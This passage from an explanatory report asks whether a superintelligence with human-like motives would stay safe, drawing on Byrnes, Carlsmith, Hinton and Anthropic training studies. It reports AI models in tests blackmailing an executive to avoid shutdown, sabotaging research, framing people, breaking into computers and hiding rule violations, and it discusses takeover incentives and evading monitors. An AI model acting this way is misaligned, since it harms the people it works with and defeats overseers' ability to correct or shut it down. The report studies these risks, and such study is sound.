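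Generous and colleagues doubt that deterrence would make sense against a powerful AI that had already escaped. Deterrence needs an opponent that notices threats, weighs costs and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment, and they think an escaped AI is unlikely to share human incentives. This objection is weaker for a human-like machine, which would fear loss much as people do. They also warn that an AI that could copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy might no longer have to fear sanctions, lawsuits or even force. That warning applies to a human-like machine too, because threats wouldn't frighten it if people could no longer carry them out.

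### Making shutdown cost less

People could also try to give the machine less reason to fight shutdown by making it less terrible. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. A model's weights are the stored numbers that determine how it behaves, so the company could in principle run a retired model again. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and to record any preferences about future models, though it didn't promise to act on them. One of its reasons was that Claude models had sometimes misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other way to object.

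Zhang and colleagues found that current models resisted restriction less than deletion, which suggests that the severity of the threat affects their behavior. But being stored rather than deleted might not reassure a human-like machine if it saw storage as death or doubted that anyone would ever wake it.

Saklakov's model can show what such a promise might achieve, if we add another assumption that is not in his paper. Suppose the machine values being in storage at 50r, half as much as running for ever, and obedient machines still face a 1 per cent risk of shutdown per step. Obedience is then worth about 75r instead of 50r, so the most the machine would give up for a takeover that was certain to succeed falls from about 49r to 24r.

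The effect of a promise to store machines on a risky takeover depends on whether people delete or store those that try and fail. If people delete them, a free takeover needs a 76 per cent chance of success to be worthwhile. If people store them too, it needs only about 51 per cent, much the same as without any promise. Anthropic's promise doesn't depend on how a model behaves, so it lowers the stakes without making rebellion a worse gamble. Operators could make the promise conditional on good behaviour, but a machine would then trust it less if it feared a false accusation. Keeping the weights also means giving up termination, since somebody could steal or restart the stored copy.

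Some safety researchers go further and propose giving AIs whatever they want, such as a high score for a current model's work, when this takes few resources and nobody has caught them undermining human control. Hunger is harmless in most people, but almost anyone might steal if they had no other way to eat. Satisfying AIs' small wants could similarly remove an avoidable reason to rebel. AIs might also be more honest about their wants if they trusted developers to meet them.

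The proposal has several weaknesses. An AI might work less hard once it had what it wanted. It might also hide its more ambitious wants, which it would be freer to pursue after its smaller ones were satisfied. People could easily give a human-like machine company, praise, varied work and notice before a shutdown, but freedom would be much harder to grant. Even a machine with every comfort might hate living at other people's mercy.

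Comforts would work best alongside a low risk of shutdown. If the risk to an obedient machine was 0.1 per cent per step, comforts that made each step 10 per cent better would raise the value of obedience to about 100r, slightly more than the value of a free and certain takeover. At a risk of 1 per cent, the comforts would have to make each step almost twice as good. These figures assume that the machine would lose its comforts by taking over and would not value freedom in itself. If freedom also made each step 10 per cent better, the comforts would have to make each step about 20 per cent better, even at the lower risk.

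## Whether conscience and sympathy would survive superhuman power

A superintelligence that nobody could catch, punish or pay would still be safe if it didn't want to misuse its power. People often have similar power over someone weaker. A night nurse could do almost anything to an unconscious patient, and nearly all night nurses do no harm. Whether a machine with human-like motives would be as reliable depends on why people don't abuse such power.

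### Honesty and the chance of being caught

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), Steven Byrnes debates this question with himself, as a pessimist and an optimist. Both accept that honesty, helpfulness and respect for norms come largely from the desire for approval. They disagree about whether that desire would restrain a machine far more powerful than the people around it.

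The pessimist thinks the wish for approval works mainly through fear of consequences. Byrnes considers himself unusually scrupulous about lying, and when he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. He pictures this only because getting caught is at least slightly plausible. A superintelligence could find lies so safe that the thought of getting caught would never arise, and nothing would then hold it back. On this view, the wish for approval produces cooperation only among people of similar power, who can catch and shame one another. The wish might even make a superintelligence more dangerous, because one that wanted admiration could brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it more.

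The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to someone who can't react. They may ask what Jesus would think of them, or even a cartoon character. Nobody can brainwash a cartoon character into a better opinion, so this motive gives a machine no reason to seize power. (The pessimist points out that some people write stories in which their favourite character praises them. The optimist says this is very uncommon.)

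The optimist also doubts that fear of disapproval explains Byrnes's own honesty. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, yet he will happily annoy people by disagreeing with them in public if he is confident that he is right. If he were driven by fear of disapproval, he would worry less about the lie and more about the disagreement. It seems more likely that he takes pride in being honest and correct, and hates to fall short of that standard even in private.

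Pride could keep the machine honest even when it is unlikely to be caught. Suppose, for illustration, that a lie would gain it 5 units of whatever it wants, and that it would lose 1,000 units to shame if caught. If shame is its only reason to be honest, it tells the truth as long as the chance of getting caught is above 0.5 per cent. If the chance is one in a million, the expected shame is only 0.001 units, so it lies. Now suppose that it would also lose 20 units of self-respect by lying, whether or not anyone found out. It would then refuse this lie and any other that would gain it less than 20 units. But a large enough temptation can still outweigh pride, and a superintelligence would meet larger temptations than people do.

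Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind can survive an extreme imbalance of power, depending on how the pride forms. In his example, a man called Bob could become a proud wine connoisseur in two ways. He might take up wine because people he admires think highly of connoisseurs, or he might love the taste, come to admire others who share his enthusiasm, and so become proud of sharing it. Byrnes distrusts the first way because a machine that followed it would probably learn whatever earned approval, including deceit. He would rather give the machine an inborn dislike of confusion and delight in understanding, and hope that these grow into pride in being honest and clear with others.

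He thinks his own scrupulousness developed this way, and admits that part of the plan's appeal may be its familiarity. His pessimist finds the plan terrifyingly convoluted and doubts that it would stay stable in a machine that could modify itself. Even if the plan worked, the machine would have one carefully chosen human temperament. A machine with ordinary human motives would presumably have the ordinary mixture of pride and fear of exposure, in proportions its makers might not know.

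### What people do without an audience or a rival

The pessimist also argues that even sincere pride may need regular contact with reality. People tend to start behaving strangely or badly when they are cut off from others or have unchecked power over them. The optimist suggests that this might depend on some feature of the brain that designers could adjust. The pessimist doubts it, because designers would face a dilemma over whether a machine's gut reactions to right and wrong should keep changing. If the machine keeps learning from people's reactions, it may eventually find ways to produce those reactions without the conduct that was supposed to earn them. If it stops learning from them, its old lessons may lose their meaning as its understanding of the world changes. Byrnes thinks that human societies face the same dilemma and that neither option is comfortable.

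Everyday behavior gives some support to the view that conscience and sympathy would survive superhuman power. People tip in restaurants they will never visit again and return wallets they could have kept. But research on deterrence has found that many offenders break the law because they don't expect to be caught. People evidently behave well both from conscience or sympathy and from fear of being caught, and the strength of these motives varies from person to person.

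It would be hard to measure how much restraint would remain if nobody could ever find out what a person did. An experimenter can hide participants' choices from one another, but the participants know that a researcher will see the results. They also bring habits formed over a lifetime among people who could catch them. The stakes are usually small too, and someone who is honest about $10 in a laboratory might lie to gain permanent control of a country.

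The evidence about great power comes mostly from rulers. Byrnes's optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about 30 years and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. But his government also detained political opponents without trial, some of them for years, so he is a mixed example. George Washington is a better one, since he gave up command of a victorious army and later the presidency. There are also many counterexamples, such as Stalin.

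Such cases can't show whether power changes people or attracts those who were already ruthless. If power mainly reveals character, the makers of a brain emulation could protect themselves by choosing a decent volunteer, but if it corrupts, even a decent volunteer might become dangerous. The cases are also limited because no ruler has been as independent as a superintelligence, which might need nobody. Lee had voters, colleagues and neighbouring countries to deal with, and even Stalin needed soldiers to obey him and would eventually die.

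A superintelligence's copies might be the only others able to understand what it was doing. A thousand copies watching one another could provide the company and the risk of being caught that seem to keep people honest. But they would enforce their own standards, which might come to put loyalty to one another before loyalty to people.

### Why sympathy is not enough

Sympathy seems not to depend on the risk of getting caught, because a machine that feels bad when people suffer will feel bad whether or not anyone is watching. But Byrnes thinks it would be dangerous as the main motive of a powerful machine. The machine would learn to want more pleasure and less displeasure in the world, and it could pursue that goal as ruthlessly as any other. It might put everyone on heroin drips, or kill them all and fill the universe with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible.

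People would object to the drips, but a purely sympathetic machine would treat an objection as just another unpleasant feeling. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a drip raised someone's pleasure from 5 units a day to 50 for the next 20,000 days, or about 55 years. The gain would be 900,000 units. If the person spent the first day in terror, and this reduced the total by 1,000 units, the machine would still count 899,000 in favour of going ahead. It could also sedate them first to prevent the terror.

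In people, pride and respect for others' wishes restrain such impulses. Most people wouldn't force a stranger into a lifetime of artificial bliss, even if they were sure the stranger would enjoy it. Byrnes's optimist argues that a machine could have a similar balance. Sympathy would override every other motive if it were strong enough and have no effect if it were weak enough, so there should be a range in between where it does something useful without taking over. The pessimist grants this but points out that nobody knows where the range is.

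Greater power could also make the range narrower. Suppose the machine loses a million units of self-respect when it overrides someone's wishes, so it leaves people off the drip in the example above. If it invented a drug that was twice as pleasant, the gain would be about 1.9 million units, and it would give people the drug against their wishes unless its sympathy were only about half as strong. A balance between sympathy and self-respect that is safe at one level of technology might therefore be unsafe at the next.

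The pessimist also worries about slower failures. A machine that wanted bliss for everyone but was proud of following social norms might gradually change the norms until people accepted the drips. It might do this unintentionally, much as human cultures drift without anyone planning it. The optimist answers that a superintelligence would have far more foresight than a culture, so it could notice where its influence was leading and disapprove. Byrnes ends up thinking the problem is solvable in principle but could easily happen in practice.

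The machine's sympathy would also have to be directed at the right beings. Byrnes thinks people have inborn detectors for faces, voices, touch and ways of moving, which usually direct their concern towards other people but sometimes misfire. If a machine's detectors were too narrow, it might care no more about people than most people care about bacteria, and if they were too broad, it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes would tune the machine to care specifically about people and rely on people to want animals treated well.

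### Hinton's maternal instincts

At the Ai4 conference in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said he doubted that technology companies could keep people dominant over AI systems, according to the Greek news site Madata (2026). He suggested building "maternal instincts" into the systems instead. He argued that a mother and her baby are the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. Evolution made the mother care so much that she can't ignore the baby's cries.

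A post on the Chinese portal Sina (2026) quotes Hinton as saying that humanity would be finished if a superintelligent AI's concern for itself outweighed its protection of people. A human-like fear of death would pose this danger. But many parents would risk their lives for a child, and a machine that felt the same way about people might accept shutdown to keep them safe.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, rejected Hinton's framing and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. A mother's care doesn't guarantee her child that agency. A baby can make its mother get up at three in the morning, but it can't make her do something she thinks would harm it. A motherly superintelligence might keep people away from its off switch as firmly as a parent keeps a toddler away from the stove, because it would believe they needed its protection. Most children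 also grow up and take charge of their lives, whereas people might never catch up with the machine.

Others question whether AI could have instincts. When Hinton repeated the proposal in New York in 2026, it set off a dispute with cognitive scientists over whether AI is a new kind of entity or a tool for making predictions, according to TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026). That dispute matters less here, because this report assumes a machine with human-like motives. The harder problem is building the instinct, which Hinton has said he doesn't know how to do. Byrnes doubts that love would be easier to build than sympathy and the wish for approval. He thinks it would take much the same engineering, so designers would still have to decide whom the machine should love and stop it from forcing happiness on those people.

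Maternal care is also partial. Mothers usually put their own children ahead of other people's, and a machine might come to regard its copies, or only its owner's compatriots, as its children.

Hinton doesn't say that machines already have such instincts. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), he says that today's systems mainly pursue whatever goal people give them, not people's well-being. He also doesn't rely on instincts alone. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

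### Refusing to act

A kind machine could take over because it wanted to help people. Byrnes considers building one with modified human social instincts that would protect the world from dangerous AI on its own initiative. He expects it to escape human control irreversibly, and hopes that it would at least be a benevolent dictator. People sometimes break the law because they believe that obeying it would be wrong, and a superintelligence that saw people about to make a terrible mistake might similarly feel obliged to stop them.

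Carlsmith therefore puts less weight on whether an AI shares human goals. He argues that even an AI with perfect goals would have reason to take over, because power would help it achieve them. The future might turn out well, but people would still have lost control. He prefers AIs that follow instructions and refuse "rogue" actions such as resisting shutdown or seizing power, even when those actions would serve their goals.

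This refusal has to apply to the action itself. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who won't tell a lie now, even though refusing will predictably lead them to tell five later. Someone who wanted to minimise their total lies would tell the first one. Similarly, an AI that wanted to obey as many instructions as possible over its lifetime would have a reason to resist shutdown, since it can't obey any while it is off. An AI that asks only whether its next action follows its instructions would lack that reason and allow the shutdown.

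Carlsmith thinks such restraint can tolerate flaws that would be disastrous in an AI's goals. He compares picking out photographs of cats with creating the most cat-like image possible. A program with a slightly odd idea of a cat can still sort most photographs correctly, but if it searches for the most cat-like image, it may produce something no person would recognise. An AI that pushed the world towards a slightly wrong goal would be somewhat like the program searching for that image, while an AI that ruled out rogue actions would be more like the one sorting photographs. He therefore thinks the restraint need not be human-like, and that an AI guided by "schmonesty" instead of honesty could still be safe.

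He concedes several weaknesses:

- An AI that won't lie may find a way to take over without lying. The more routes to power it has, the less it helps to block a few of them, and this would be true even of an AI with perfect human virtues.
- The refusal needs the right strength. If it is too weak, a big enough prize will outweigh it. If it is too strong, the AI may become obsessed with avoiding the slightest risk of breaking a rule and be useless for anything else. Carlsmith doubts that absolute prohibitions are a good idea.
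- An AI's concepts may stop fitting the world as it learns more, so that its idea of lying no longer covers everything it should.
- It might build a successor that lacks its scruples.
- More opportunities to gain power bring a stronger incentive to use them, which Carlsmith compares to the way power corrupts people.

Most of these get worse as the AI becomes more capable. Carlsmith is most hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, whose options people can still restrict, and he hopes they will help find safer ways of building superintelligence.

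His most troubling concession is that an advanced mind may tend to want to act freely for its own ends. He wonders whether developers would be forever fighting that tendency if they tried to build a mind that willingly accepted restrictions, changes to its values and even death. He raises this possibility about advanced minds in general, but a human-like machine would have the wish for freedom from the beginning. Human-likeness may therefore make this kind of restraint harder to achieve, although people do sometimes keep a promise long after they have come to regret it.

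Byrnes thinks aiming for an obedient assistant would be harder and worse than his own plan. A machine that wanted people's immediate approval would flatter them, and one that wanted their eventual approval might brainwash them. A machine that took pride in being helpful in the ordinary sense would still flatter people, because they don't usually think it kind to keep telling someone they are wrong. He would prefer a machine that loved finding out the truth, told people even when they didn't want to hear it, and left the decisions to them. But he says he hates this plan too and expects it to fail, because a machine that cared too little about the future would ignore what mattered, and one that cared too much would escape and take over the job itself.

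### What training has achieved

Developers can already test whether moral training carries over to situations it didn't cover. For *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic returned to the fictional dilemmas in which Claude models had blackmailed an executive to avoid shutdown. They used older models trained on text collected before the scenario became public. Across three tests that tempted it to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time.

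Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down very similar temptations, which lowered the rate of misbehaviour only to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the AI's reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. They then trained the model on conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Misbehaviour fell almost to zero, even though they had trained the model only to give advice and the tests required it to act. Getting similar results from examples that resembled the tests took about 28 times as much text.

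The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Before training, another Claude model rewrote each answer to fit the company's written account of how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, the rate was 19 per cent. The model trained on the advice also did better in a broader audit than the models trained on cases like those in the test, which suggests that it learned more than how to pass the test.

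After the training, the model wrote in one test that an AI that would blackmail its operators is "exactly the kind of AI that *should* be shut down". This sounds like the pride in character that Byrnes's optimist has in mind, since the model judged the act by what sort of AI would do it and didn't mention getting caught. But a model can learn to write such sentences without having the motive they express. Its improved conduct is better evidence, though the tests were fictional and gave it no real power over anyone.

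The restraint also seems to depend partly on which character the model takes itself to be. In a test before the new training, Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage cancer research if the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. A person who behaved well only under their own name would not have much of a conscience. A machine that rebuilt itself as thoroughly as Bess's android might likewise stop identifying with the character its makers had trained.

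Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In related experiments, the benefits lasted through further training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models could learn different values from identical later training if they had first been trained on different documents about their intended values. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that, for the model it tested, training on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs made no substantial difference in more realistic chats and tasks. This kind of early training may work only with certain documents or certain kinds of later training.

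Lindsey, writing from inside Anthropic, was gloomier in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), saying that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since their most obvious remedy also generalized poorly and the methods that worked were the best of many they tried. Real incidents also support Lindsey's assessment. After Claude models broke into other organisations' computers during tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed this partly to motivated reasoning, which often makes people's consciences fail too, and to a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

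A superintelligence would have to apply its lessons to situations much less like those it was trained on. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum post, compares this to teaching a program to recognise forks. Recognising a similar fork from a familiar angle is an easy test, while recognising a wooden fork with two prongs in strange lighting is much harder. Training a chatbot and hoping that it will behave well when it runs the world would be more like the harder test. Kutasov and colleagues say that nobody knows whether their methods will keep working as models become more capable, and that they can't rule out situations in which Claude would do something catastrophic.

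Someone can think well of current models and still doubt that their restraint would last. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025) writes that if he had to choose between the values Claude 3 Opus would reach after ideal reflection and those an average person would reach, he would probably choose Claude's, but he remains very worried about future systems. Choosing an average person would not be very reassuring anyway, since nobody knows what an average person would do with a superintelligence's power.

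To predict what a machine would do with such power, its operators would need to know whether it behaves well from pride or because it might get caught. Both motives can produce the same conduct as long as people can catch it misbehaving. Lindsey notes that AI systems have already tried to cover up rule violations, and that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Researchers are developing ways to read a model's internal activity directly, but these methods would have to work on a superintelligence before it became too powerful for the risk of getting caught to deter it.
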